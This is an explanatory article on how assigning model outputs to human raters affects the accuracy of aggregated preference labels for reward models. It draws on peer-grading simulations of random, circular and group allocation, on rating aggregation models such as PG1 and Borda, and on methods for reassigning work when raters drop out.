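# How the allocation of model outputs to human raters affects the accuracy of aggregated preference labels

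## Why it matters who rates what

Companies that build language models, the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments. They pay people, called raters, to record which of two model responses is better, or how good a single response is. Having every rater judge every response, or output, would cost too much, so each output goes to only some of the raters. The rule or plan for deciding which ones is called the allocation. Some raters are stricter than others and some are more careful, and the allocation determines whether those differences cancel out when the developer combines the judgments or are mistaken for differences between the outputs.

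### From a prompt to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked several outputs from the company's models. OpenAI used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a higher number for outputs the contractors would be likely to prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The prompts in this last stage had no human labels. OpenAI used the reward model's scores in place of the contractors' judgments, so errors in their combined judgments could carry over into the finished model.

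A preference label records that a rater judged one output better than another for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to various language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer.

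Developers still collect preference labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training material. The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas (a site that compares companies' published terms), mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection".

When several raters judge the same pair, the developer must aggregate their answers into one label, most simply by majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, object that a majority vote treats all raters as equally reliable and independent, and that many items never receive enough ratings for a vote to be informative. One remedy is to give more accurate raters more weight, which requires estimating each rater's accuracy. Another is to record the split as a "soft"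 label. If three out of four raters prefer output X, a majority vote records a win for X, while a soft label records 0.75. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on the two kinds of label. If only one rater judges a pair, that rater's choice becomes the label.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two rewards into a probability. If X's reward exceeds Y's by d, a rater prefers X with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). When d is 0.5, that probability is 62 percent. As Liu and colleagues note, the formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged.

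### Scores and comparisons

A rater can score one output by itself, for instance on a scale of 0 to 100, or choose between two outputs. The score contains more information because it allows about a hundred answers instead of two. But a rater's strictness doesn't affect the choice, because a strict rater is strict with both outputs.

Whether scoring or comparing works better depends on how noisy people are at each. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to score items with numbers or to compare them in pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons to see which group had ordered the items better. Direct comparison did better in all seven experiments. When participants judged the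 areas of circles, 6 percent of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18 percent of converted ones; for distances between cities, the figures were 17 and 46 percent. The gap almost disappeared for advertising taglines (29 against 31 percent), the task closest to judging a language model's writing. Taglines have no right answer, so those figures measure disagreement between participants. Under the researchers' theoretical model, error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as the number of judgments grows, so comparisons are more accurate only if the noise in each one is low enough.

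Comparisons are noisy too, even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to rejudge pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

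### Two raters, two outputs

The simplest model of a score has three parts:

observed score = true quality + severity + random error

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score low or high. It is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one, though some fields use the opposite signs. Random error is everything that varies from one judgment to the next, such as a lapse of attention, and a reliable rater has little of it. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed the model for crop trials, and *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) applies it to panels that assess research and grant proposals.

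Differences in severity are easy to confuse with unreliability because both produce disagreement. A harsh rater can be perfectly consistent, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that two raters of very different severity should give different scores to the same comment. Low agreement between them is therefore not a sign of careless work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adds item difficulty as another source of error. A difficult item can lead every rater to make the same mistake, which no allocation of items to raters can correct.

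Suppose output X has a true score of 3.5 and output Y a true score of 3.0. Rater A always scores one point too low, rater B always scores one point too high, and neither makes random errors.

| Allocation | Scores for X | Scores for Y | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rates X, B rates Y | 2.5 (A) | 4.0 (B) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| A and B rate both | 2.5 (A), 4.5 (B) | 2.0 (A), 4.0 (B) | 3.5 | 3.0 |
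| A rates both, B rates only Y | 2.5 (A) | 2.0 (A), 4.0 (B) | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If A alone rates X and B alone rates Y, the worse output scores a point and a half higher. If both rate both, their harshness and leniency affect each output equally, and the better output leads by the true gap of half a point. Collecting more ratings under the split allocation would not correct the order, even if A scored X a thousand times and B scored Y a thousand times.

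When A rates both outputs and B rates only Y, the plain averages wrongly put Y ahead of X. The scores are enough to correct this error, because A and B both rated Y and B scored it two points higher. Subtracting those two points from B's score puts Y at 2.0 on A's scale, compared with 2.5 for X.

The allocation graph makes the difference visible. It has a point for every rater and every output, and a line wherever a rater judges an output:

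```
A rates X, B rates Y:            A — X        B — Y

A and B rate both:               A — X — B — Y — A

A rates both, B rates only Y:    X — A — Y — B
```

In the split allocation, the graph has two disconnected pieces. The scores give two equations with four unknowns: 2.5 = (quality of X) + (severity of A) and 4.0 = (quality of Y) + (severity of B). The true values satisfy both equations, but so do values that make both raters neutral and Y better than X by 1.5 points. No calculation on these two scores can determine which set of values is correct.

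MacKay and colleagues prove this in general. They find the qualities and severities that fit the scores with the smallest sum of squared errors by solving a system of linear equations. The solution has one free constant for each separate piece of the graph, because raising all the qualities in a piece and lowering all its severities by the same amount fits the scores equally well. If the graph is in one piece, the single constant shifts the whole scale without changing any ranking, and the convention that severities average zero removes it. With two pieces, the difference in quality between outputs in one piece and outputs in the other remains unknown.

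Some panels correct for this by shifting each rater's scores to a common average. MacKay and colleagues object that one rater may have received better work than another, in which case the shift removes a real difference. This objection is weaker when each rater has a large batch drawn at random, because the batches will then be of similar quality, but it still holds when each rater has only a handful of outputs.

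A connected graph is only the minimum needed to compare raters. In the chain X — A — Y — B, raters A and B share only output Y, so an error in rating Y carries over in full to the estimate of B's severity relative to A. If they shared more outputs, an error on any one of them would affect the estimate less.

MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 objects whose true values centred on 50 out of 100. With two assessors per object, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with plain averages, but only two or three with Fisher's method, which estimates each assessor's severity and removes it from the scores. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the correction. The simulated scores follow the model that the method assumes, and the assessors' severities vary as widely as the objects'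 quality, which leaves a lot of severity to remove.

Unconnected allocations occur in practice. PRISM, the source of the example about the South African president, gives each conversation to one participant, so no two participants ever judge the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) observes. Each participant therefore forms a separate piece of the graph. A participant's own choices between outputs remain usable, because severity cancels within them, but nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a low score from one participant means the same as a low score from another.

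### The decisions, and what counts as accurate

Whoever runs a rating project has to settle several things:

- which rater judges which outputs: at random, in closed groups, or by some regular plan
- which pairs of outputs the raters compare directly (these pairs form a graph of their own, the comparison graph, and Shah and colleagues point out that it too has to be connected)
- how many raters judge each output, when every repeat uses up a judgment that could have gone to a new output
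- who gets the next task, and whether the plan is fixed before any rating begins or adapts to the ratings as they come in
- what happens to the unfinished work when a rater drops out.

Much of the best-tested evidence on how to assign items to raters comes from student peer grading, paid crowd labelling and the evaluation of translations. How far it applies to preference labels depends on whether those raters gave scores or made comparisons, and on what the organisers wanted to measure accurately.

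A teacher grading homework needs each piece's score to be correct. Reversing X and Y fails that standard, even if the rest of the class is graded correctly.

When the goal is only to rank several models by how well they write, and each has produced many outputs, errors in individual scores can average out. If harsh and lenient raters see every model's outputs in equal proportion, severity shifts all the averages equally, even if single scores are badly off. In *Whose Gold?*, pools of raters disagree widely about individual items, but a leaderboard of a few models hides the disagreement. If a model's outputs go mostly to harsh raters, however, the ranking itself becomes less accurate. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected on news summaries, with 15 raters and 19 sources of summaries,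 most of them language models. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning had the highest raw average. Once the analysis allowed for severity and for a habit of scoring near the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback overtook both that model and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the result a proof of concept. It calls for caution because they could not estimate a joint version of their statistical model and instead fitted it to each source separately, so the results may not share one scale.

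A developer who trains a reward model mainly wants it to predict people's preferences accurately on new prompts and outputs. A wrong label on one pair does limited harm if thousands of labels on similar pairs are right. A taste shared by most raters, such as a liking for long answers, does more harm because it pushes many labels the same way and the reward model will reproduce it. Comparing two outputs cancels a rater's severity but not a shared taste, which favours one of the outputs.

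An allocation that serves one of these aims can therefore fail another. All three aims assume there is a true quality, model ranking or preference for the ratings to recover, but raters can disagree without any of them being wrong.

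## Random, circular and group allocation compared in a peer-grading simulation

Online courses with thousands of students often have students grade one another's essays or designs, because no teacher could read them all. Each piece of work is an output, and each student is also a rater. *Optimizing Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies of peer grading. About three quarters of the systems assigned raters at random, and about a fifth took account of the raters' competence. These categories are based on what the organiser knows about the raters, so they don't show how much it matters which raters' batches of work overlap.

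In *Does Student-Submission Allocation Affect Peer Assessment Accuracy?*, Ohashi, Shimizu and Yoshikawa (2022) simulated whole classes to compare a random allocation plan with two regular ones that teachers commonly use. The regular plans tended to give less accurate grades. Ohashi's doctoral thesis, *Design and Analysis of Allocation Methods for Peer Assessment in Education* (2020), gives the comparison in detail.

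### Three fixed allocations

In all three plans, students never grade their own output or grade the same output twice. Each student grades the same number of outputs, and each output receives the same number of ratings. The table shows how six students, each grading two outputs, could divide the grading.

| Rater | Random: grades the work of | Circular: grades the work of | Group: grades the work of |
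|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | 3, 6 | 6, 1 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |

In random allocation, a program goes through the students one by one and draws outputs for each from those that still need raters. If it reaches a student for whom no permitted output remains, it starts again. In circular allocation, the students are in a fixed order and each grades the next few, wrapping around to the start of the list when it ends. In group allocation, the class splits into closed groups whose members grade only each other. Teachers like circular and group allocation because both satisfy the rules with almost no effort, and groups also suit courses in which students already work in teams.

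The group plan splits the allocation graph into two parts, one for students 1 to 3 and one for students 4 to 6, while the random and circular plans keep it connected. With only two outputs per rater, any connected plan forms a single ring, so the random and circular plans have the same shape in this small example. They differ once the class is larger and each student grades more outputs.

### The PG1 model

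Ohashi combined the scores in two ways, by simple averaging and with PG1, a statistical model that Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (a MOOC is a massive open online course). PG1 uses the same three parts as Fisher's model, namely quality, severity and random error, and adds an assumption about how each of them varies:

```
quality of output u:          s_u  ~ Normal(μ0, 1/γ0)
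severity of rater v:          b_v  ~ Normal(0, 1/η0)
reliability of rater v:       τ_v  ~ Gamma(α0, β0)
score that v gives to u:      z_uv ~ Normal(s_u + b_v, 1/τ_v)
```

The sign "~" means "follows this distribution", and the second number in each Normal is the variance. The first three lines are priors, which are assumptions made before any scores are observed. Qualities cluster around an average μ0. Severities cluster around zero, so a typical rater is neither harsh nor lenient. Reliability τ is positive, and a rater with a high τ makes small random errors.

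Estimating how harsh a rater is requires knowing the true quality of the outputs they graded, but estimating that quality requires knowing how harsh everyone who graded those outputs is. Piech and colleagues address this circularity with Gibbs sampling, which starts from guesses, then repeatedly draws new qualities given the current severities and new severities given the current qualities. The estimate is the average of the draws that remain after an initial stretch is discarded. Ohashi ran 3,000 rounds, discarded the first 1,000, and set γ0, η0, α0 and β0 all to 1.

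The priors also let PG1 return an answer where Fisher's method cannot. In the earlier split allocation, harsh rater A scores only X (2.5) and lenient rater B scores only Y (4.0). If the average quality is 3.25 and quality, severity and random error each have a variance of 1, PG1 attributes a third of each score's distance from the average to quality, which puts X at 3.0 and Y at 3.5. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5, but Y still wrongly ranks above X. The priors reduce the error caused by the disconnected graph, but only links between the raters could correct the ranking.

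Piech and colleagues tried the model on 63,199 grades from two runs of a Coursera course on human-computer interaction. Each student's work went to four classmates chosen at random. For each assignment, about 160 students graded each of a few selected works, and the researchers checked the model's estimates against the average of those grades, which they treated as the true score. The course's rule, which took the median of four grades, had a root mean square error of 7.95 percentage points in the first run and 6.43 in the second. (This measure squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more.) PG1 reduced these errors to 5.40 and 4.81.

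A version that estimated severity but gave all students the same reliability did almost as well, at 5.42 and 4.84. Some of the gain over the median may come from the prior on quality, which the median lacks. Estimating each student's reliability added little because four or five grades per student are too few to estimate it well. In a test on artificial data, it made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten works each.

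### Random against circular allocation

The Coursera data come only from random assignment, so they can't show whether another plan would have done worse, but Ohashi's simulation can. He generated artificial classes with qualities spread evenly from 1 to 5, severities from −1 to 1 and reliabilities from 1 to 2. The classes ranged from 5 to 1,000 students, and each output received 3, 5 or 10 ratings. For every combination, he created 500 data sets and compared the estimates with the true qualities. With 1,000 students, the average errors were as follows.

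| Ratings per output | Simple averaging, either plan | PG1, random allocation | PG1, circular allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.361 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.241 | 0.263 |

Simple averaging has the same error under both plans because the simulation draws rater severities independently, so one set of five raters is as good as another. Overlap between batches matters only to methods that use it to estimate how harsh each rater is. In this simulation, random allocation therefore helps an organiser only if they correct the scores for severity.

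The published figures also show how much a correction could achieve. An error of 0.408 with five ratings implies a variance of 0.83 for a single rating (0.408² × 5). Severities spread evenly from −1 to 1 contribute 0.33 of that and random error the other 0.50. If the severities were known exactly, averaging the corrected scores would leave an error of √(0.50/5), or about 0.32. PG1 covers about half of the distance from 0.408 to 0.32 under random allocation and about a quarter under circular allocation. (The stated range of reliabilities would imply a variance of 0.69 for random error, but 0.50 fits the published errors for 3, 5 and 10 ratings alike.)

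With five ratings per output, random allocation's advantage over circular allocation is small in absolute terms, at 0.024 of a point on a five-point scale. Error in these results is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so circular allocation would need about 14 percent more ratings to match random allocation at five ratings per output, and about 19 percent more at ten. The advantage grows with the number of ratings because each student also grades more outputs, which provides more data for PG1's estimate of that student's severity.

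Random and circular allocation hardly differ in classes of five or ten students, because everyone is close to everyone else under either plan. With random allocation and ten ratings per output, enlarging the class from 20 to 1,000 students lowers PG1's error from 94 to 84 percent of the simple average's error. With circular allocation, the drop is only from 93 to 91 percent.

Ohashi suggests that distance in the allocation graph explains the difference. Under circular allocation with five outputs each, rater 10 grades outputs 11 to 15. Rater 11 also grades four of these and rater 14 grades one, but rater 15 grades none. Each rater therefore shares outputs with only eight others, four on each side. In a ring of 1,000 students, a comparison between raters on opposite sides has to pass through 125 such overlaps, each of which adds its own random error. If one stretch of the ring happens to contain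 lenient raters, PG1 can easily overestimate the quality of the work they graded.

Under random allocation, a rater shares each of their five outputs with four other raters, usually 20 different people in all. Those 20 share outputs with about 320 more, so nearly the whole class is within three or four steps. Ohashi offers this short distance only as a possible explanation, and the simulation doesn't isolate its effect. The number of direct neighbours may matter just as much, because the severities of 20 people average out better than those of eight.

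### Closed groups

Ohashi did not simulate group allocation in the main experiment. He used the results for small classes as results for groups, reasoning that a closed group is a small class with random allocation inside it. With five ratings per output, PG1's error was 95 percent of the simple average's error in classes of 10 and 89 percent in classes of 1,000. Ohashi concluded that splitting a large class into groups makes the estimates worse.

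A later chapter of the thesis supports this with a simulation of 100 students in ten groups of ten, where each student grades the other nine in the group. PG1's error was 99.7 percent of the simple average's, so the correction barely helped. Any two outputs in a group have nearly the same raters, so the group's harshness or leniency shifts all ten outputs by nearly the same amount and leaves PG1 very little to correct within the group. There is a lot to correct between groups, but no student grades outputs from another group.

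Ohashi then replaced some of the nine ratings with random ones that could cross group lines:

| Random ratings out of nine | PG1's error relative to simple averaging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.854 |

One random rating per student gave about two thirds of the improvement that four gave. Four gave a result about as good as fully random allocation with ten ratings per output in a class of the same size (0.852). A course that wants groups for teaching reasons can therefore keep them and lose little accuracy. Ohashi also used random replacements to improve an adaptive allocation that tends to produce ring-like graphs.

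### How far the simulation can be trusted

The artificial scores follow PG1's assumptions that each rater has one constant severity and that errors are independent. Real raters may be harsh on one kind of work and lenient on another, or become more or less severe as they get tired. Piech and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between students' estimated severity on one assignment and on the next.

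Ohashi's only real ratings came from ten paid workers who each judged 30 word-similarity tasks. He drew small subsets of these, with 4 to 10 tasks and 3, 5 or 7 ratings per task. PG1's errors were 5 to 11 percent larger than those of simple averaging in every setting, which Ohashi attributes to the small amount of data. With three ratings per task, PG1's disadvantage shrank from 8 percent with four tasks to 5 percent with ten, and he takes this as a sign that random allocation beats closed groups. This is weak support, because simple averaging was the better choice for these data, and the allocation method made no difference to simple averaging in the simulation. He did not compare circular and random allocation on real ratings because the simulation had shown little difference between them in such small sets.

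Preference labels don't gain the specific benefit that Ohashi measured, because comparing outputs already cancels out a rater's severity. His result applies to projects that collect scores, mainly those where many raters each score only a few outputs. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT each handled hundreds of prompts, and overlap matters less when batches are that large and drawn at random.

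### Rankings instead of scores

Overlap between batches can still matter when raters only put outputs in order. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, simulated about 1,000 students who each rank a small bundle of papers. In their first experiments every student ranks the bundle perfectly, so any mistake in the final ranking comes from the allocation and the aggregation method.

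The simulation used three kinds of bundles: random ones, closed groups in which several students all rank the same papers, and separate blocks designed so that any two papers in a block appear together in exactly one bundle. It also used two rules for merging the rankings. The Borda rule gives a paper points for its place in each bundle (with three papers, three points for first place, two for second and one for third) and orders the papers by their totals. Random serial dictatorship takes the order of pairs from the students' rankings, adds any order that follows logically (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z), and decides the remaining pairs at random. The table gives the percentage of all pairs of papers ordered correctly; random guessing would average 50%.

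| Papers per bundle | Borda: random | Borda: blocks | Borda: closed groups | Serial: random | Serial: blocks | Serial: closed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 81.6 | 94.6 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| 12 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.3 | 98.9 | 76.0 | 68.5 |

Closed groups do badly under both rules. With three papers per bundle, a paper in a closed group is compared with the same two papers three times, and perfect raters return the same ranking each time. A mediocre paper grouped with two weak ones therefore gets the maximum of nine points and ties with the best paper in the class. In random bundles, it would usually be compared with six different papers and be less likely to benefit from weak competition.

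The blocks separate this effect from connectedness. Like the closed groups, they have no comparisons linking them to each other, yet the Borda rule does as well with them as with random bundles, because each paper is still compared with many different papers and papers are assigned to blocks at random. The serial rule works only through chains of comparisons, and no chain connects papers in different blocks. Whether a disconnected graph reduces accuracy therefore depends on the aggregation rule. Similarly, circular allocation in Ohashi's simulation harmed PG1 but not simple averages.

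Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that, under the Borda rule with perfect raters, the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most a constant divided by the bundle size k, however large the class, if no two papers share more than one bundle. For other allocations they can guarantee only a constant divided by the square root of k. The constants are about 49 and 120, so even the first bound places no limit on the error for bundles of fewer than 50 papers. In simulations with bundles of practical size, the error also fell faster with random bundles than with closed groups. Going from 3 to 12 papers per bundle cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 17 to 4 percent with random bundles, and from 27 to 13 percent with closed groups.

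Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016) used only random bundles in their follow-up, *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, because these had proved almost as good as the specially designed ones and are easy to generate for any class size. Their earlier simulations with error-prone students had also used only random bundles, so the size of random bundles' advantage over closed groups with such students is still unknown. It is probably smaller than with error-free students, because a second ranking of the same papers is no longer redundant when the first may contain mistakes.

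### Better groups or outside raters

In *Group optimization to maximize peer assessment accuracy*, Uto, Nguyen and Ueno tested whether a course that has to use groups can improve accuracy by choosing them deliberately. Their program uses each rater's severity and consistency to search for groups that maximise precision for the least precisely graded student. In simulations with 15 or 30 students, the optimised groups were hardly more accurate than random ones, even when the program was given the raters' true characteristics. Consistent raters are scarce, and adding one to a group removes that rater from another.

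The researchers then added raters from outside the group and tested this on real ratings. In the test, 34 university students wrote four essays each and graded everyone else's. The researchers deleted ratings to imitate various allocations and measured how far each student's rank moved from the rank based on all the data. With five groups, the average shift was 4.67 places for random groups and 4.61 for optimised ones. Adding three randomly chosen outside raters per student reduced the shift to 3.93 places, and adding three chosen by the program reduced it to 3.66.

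Those outsiders also added three ratings per essay to the five or six from the group, so part of the improvement is due to more data. To remove this effect, Uto and colleagues ran a simulation in which each outsider replaced the least informative member of the group. Accuracy still improved in every setting. But the program had selected the outsiders for their precision, so the improvement may come from better raters as much as from links between groups. Ohashi's simulation is clearer evidence that the links help, because he chose the replacements at random and added no ratings.

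## Replacing raters who drop out

The peer-grading simulations described so far assume that every student finishes the assigned reviews, but many real students don't. Paul and colleagues mention a course in which three students received no evaluations, even though each submission went to three reviewers.

Suppose a project plans three ratings per output, and each rating has a 20 percent chance of never arriving, independently of the others. Of 1,000 outputs, about 512 (1,000 × 0.8³) would get all three ratings, 384 would get two, 96 would get one and 8 would get none. Planning four ratings raises the share of outputs with at least three from 51 to 82 percent, and planning five raises it to 94 percent. This approach is wasteful because, with four planned, 41 percent of outputs get an unnecessary fourth rating while 18 percent still have fewer than three.

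These shares are the same for random, circular and group allocation if raters drop out independently of one another. They depend only on how many different raters an output has and how likely each is to leave. It makes no difference whether raters abandon single tasks or all their work at once, because each rater rates any output at most once.

Allocation does matter when raters leave together, for instance because a whole team or shift stops work. If each team has a 20 percent chance of leaving, the result depends on whether an output's three raters belong to the same team:

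| Ratings left | Three raters from three teams | Three raters from one team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% of outputs | 80% of outputs |
| 2 | 38% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 20% |

Outputs keep 2.4 ratings on average in both columns, but in the right-hand column a fifth of them lose all their ratings. Closed groups have this effect whenever the groups match the teams. Circular allocation has nearly the same effect if the list of raters is ordered by shift, because raters next to each other on the list then tend to leave together. Choosing each output's raters from different teams avoids the problem.

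Dropout also removes lines from the allocation graph. If each rater judges two outputs and the raters form a single ring, one departure turns the ring into a chain. A second can split the chain in two, and differences in rater severity between the two pieces then can't be corrected.

### Assigning work on request

A fixed plan assigns work to raters before anyone knows whether they will do it. The alternative is to assign one task at a time, when a rater asks for it. Ohashi, Asano and colleagues (2019), in *Give and Take*, proposed such a rule for peer grading, called RRB ("reviewing-reviewed balanced"). They wanted to make peer grading fairer, because students who review diligently but receive few reviews in return may not take part again.

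RRB keeps a balance for each student, equal to the reviews the student has given minus the reviews the student has received. Each request then goes through the same steps:

1. A student who has finished any earlier review asks for another.
2. The program excludes the student's own work and everything this student has already reviewed.
3. Among the remaining authors, it finds the one with the highest balance and assigns that author's work. If several authors tie, it picks one of them at random.

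Ohashi illustrates the rule with five students, a to e, who make seven requests. The last five columns show everyone's balance after each assignment.

| Request | Reviewer | Author | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e (random) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | d | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | b | d | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | a | b | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | c | a | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
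| 6 | d | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | c | d | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The total imbalance is the sum of the absolute values of these balances. Here it stays at 2 throughout. Student e, who never reviews anything, receives only one review, by chance.

Ohashi proves that the total imbalance never exceeds 4k² − 4k + 2, where k is the largest number of reviews any one student has written, as long as the class has more than k² + k + 1 students. If nobody writes more than four reviews, the limit is 50 for any class of at least 22 students.

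The limit doesn't grow with the class because a review can increase the total imbalance only in narrow circumstances. Each review raises the reviewer's balance by one and lowers the author's by one, so the total grows only if the reviewer's balance was zero or higher and the author's was zero or lower. Since RRB picks the available author with the highest balance, this happens only when no available author has a positive balance. Then only the reviewer and the authors whose work the reviewer has already covered can have a positive balance. There are at most k such authors, and none of them can have a balance above k, so the total stays on the order of k². The condition on class size also rules out the case where every available author has received more reviews than they gave.

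Ohashi tested the rule on records from two open courses on Canvas Network, an online teaching platform. The records show how many reviews each student wrote and when, but not whose work they reviewed. He therefore replayed the requests in timestamp order and used each method to assign the work. RRB ended with an imbalance of 12 in both courses. A fixed random plan with three reviews per student ended with 724 in the larger course and 90 in the smaller one. One person in the larger course had written 25 reviews just before the deadline. Ohashi took this person to be a staff member filling gaps and reduced the number to three.

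When nobody drops out, the fixed plan balances reviews better than RRB. In a simulated class of 1,000 students who each write exactly three reviews, the fixed plan has zero imbalance, while RRB leaves a small one. RRB has no information about who will ask for another review, and when the requests stop, the last students to review have not yet received all the reviews they are due.

An extended rule, ARRB, is also meant to give every work reviewers of similar average ability. It subtracts a penalty from an author's balance if the new reviewer would move the average ability of that author's reviewers away from the class average. ARRB kept the number of reviews about as balanced as RRB did and usually spread ability more evenly, though it did slightly worse on both measures with the smaller course's timestamps. Ohashi measured ability crudely, treating students who wrote longer comments as better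 reviewers. Ohashi, Asano and colleagues published both rules in a 2020 journal article, *Adaptive Balanced Allocation for Peer Assessments*.

### Why RRB drifts toward circular allocation

People often do several reviews in one sitting, which produces a regular pattern under RRB. Suppose each student requests three reviews in a row. Student 1 gets three random works and finishes with a balance of +3. Student 2 therefore gets student 1's work, then two random ones. Student 3 gets the work of students 2 and 1, then one random work. From student 4 onwards, no assignment is random, because the three students who have just finished always have the highest balances. Student 4 reviews the work of students 3, 2 and 1, student 5 reviews the work of students 4, 3 and 2, and so on.

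Apart from the first few students, this is the same as circular allocation, and it loses as much accuracy under PG1. In a class of 50 with five ratings per output, the loss is about 5 percent of the simple average's error, and mixing in random assignments can recover at most that much.

Ohashi's remedy is to replace RRB's choice with a random one at regular intervals. In the simulated class of 50, making one assignment in 25 random improved PG1's accuracy and left the imbalance almost unchanged. More frequent random assignments improved accuracy further. When students did all their reviews in one sitting, the imbalance didn't rise noticeably until one assignment in five was random, but fewer random assignments were enough to raise it when several students' requests alternated.

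Random replacements aren't always necessary. With the timestamps from the larger Canvas course, they hardly changed the accuracy. Ohashi suggests this was because so many students were reviewing at the same time that RRB's assignments were already well mixed.

### When the raters did not write the outputs

Paid raters judge a language model's outputs, not one another's, so there is no balance between reviews given and received to maintain. RRB's priorities would also be wrong here, because under perfect balance a student who reviews nothing receives no reviews, while a developer normally wants every output rated.

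Handing out tasks on request and giving priority to the output with the largest shortfall both carry over. Each output has a target number of ratings, such as three. When a rater requests a task, they get the output furthest below its target among those they haven't yet judged. If all targets are equal, this is the output with the fewest ratings.

Ties are much more common under this rule than under RRB, and how the program breaks them affects the allocation graph. Suppose it takes tied outputs in list order and each rater does five in a row. The first rater gets outputs 1 to 5, the next gets 6 to 10, and so on to the end of the list, where the program starts again. If the number of outputs is a multiple of five, later passes repeat the same sets of five, which creates closed groups. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

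de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013), in *CrowdGrader*, describe a working system with a similar rule. CrowdGrader lets students grade one another's homework, and the researchers used it mainly in programming classes at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It assigns one submission at a time, originally to keep students from mixing up their reviews. For each submission, the program counts "likely reviews", which are completed reviews plus those it assigned only a short time ago, and it chooses a submission with the lowest count. An unfinished review stops counting after a while, so the program offers the submission to someone else.

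The early assignments still left some submissions with few or no reviews. The researchers then improved the program's predictions of which pending reviews students would complete.

| Assignment | Submissions | Reviews due per student | Average received | Fewest received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 1 | 60 | 6 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Android 3 | 68 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Android 5 | 57 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| C++ 1 | 102 | 5 | 4.6 | 0 |
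| C++ 2 | 97 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| C++ 4 | 97 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |

The most useful comparison is between Android 1 and Android 5, which had almost the same average number of reviews per submission, but the submission with the fewest reviews received two in one and five in the other. The C++ class improved less clearly after its first assignment. These were not controlled experiments, and CrowdGrader also discouraged dropout by basing part of each student's grade, commonly a quarter, on reviewing.

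Other systems set a deadline and reassign the task if the rater misses it. *A dynamic review allocation approach for peer assessment in technology enhanced learning* (Badea and Popescu, 2022) describes two peer-grading systems that give an overdue review to another student. One, by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues, times each reviewer from when they receive the work. In simulations it greatly reduced the number of committed students who got no reviews, but its designers didn't test it in a real course.

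Reissuing abandoned tasks takes fewer ratings than planning extra ones from the start, and more outputs end up with all three ratings. If replacements also abandon a fifth of their tasks, one round of reissuing cuts the share of missing ratings from 20 to 4 percent, and 88 percent of outputs then have all three. This takes an average of 2.9 completed ratings per output. Planning four ratings per output takes 3.2, and only 82 percent of outputs reach three. A short deadline for reissuing takes work away from slow raters who would have finished, but a long one delays the replacement.

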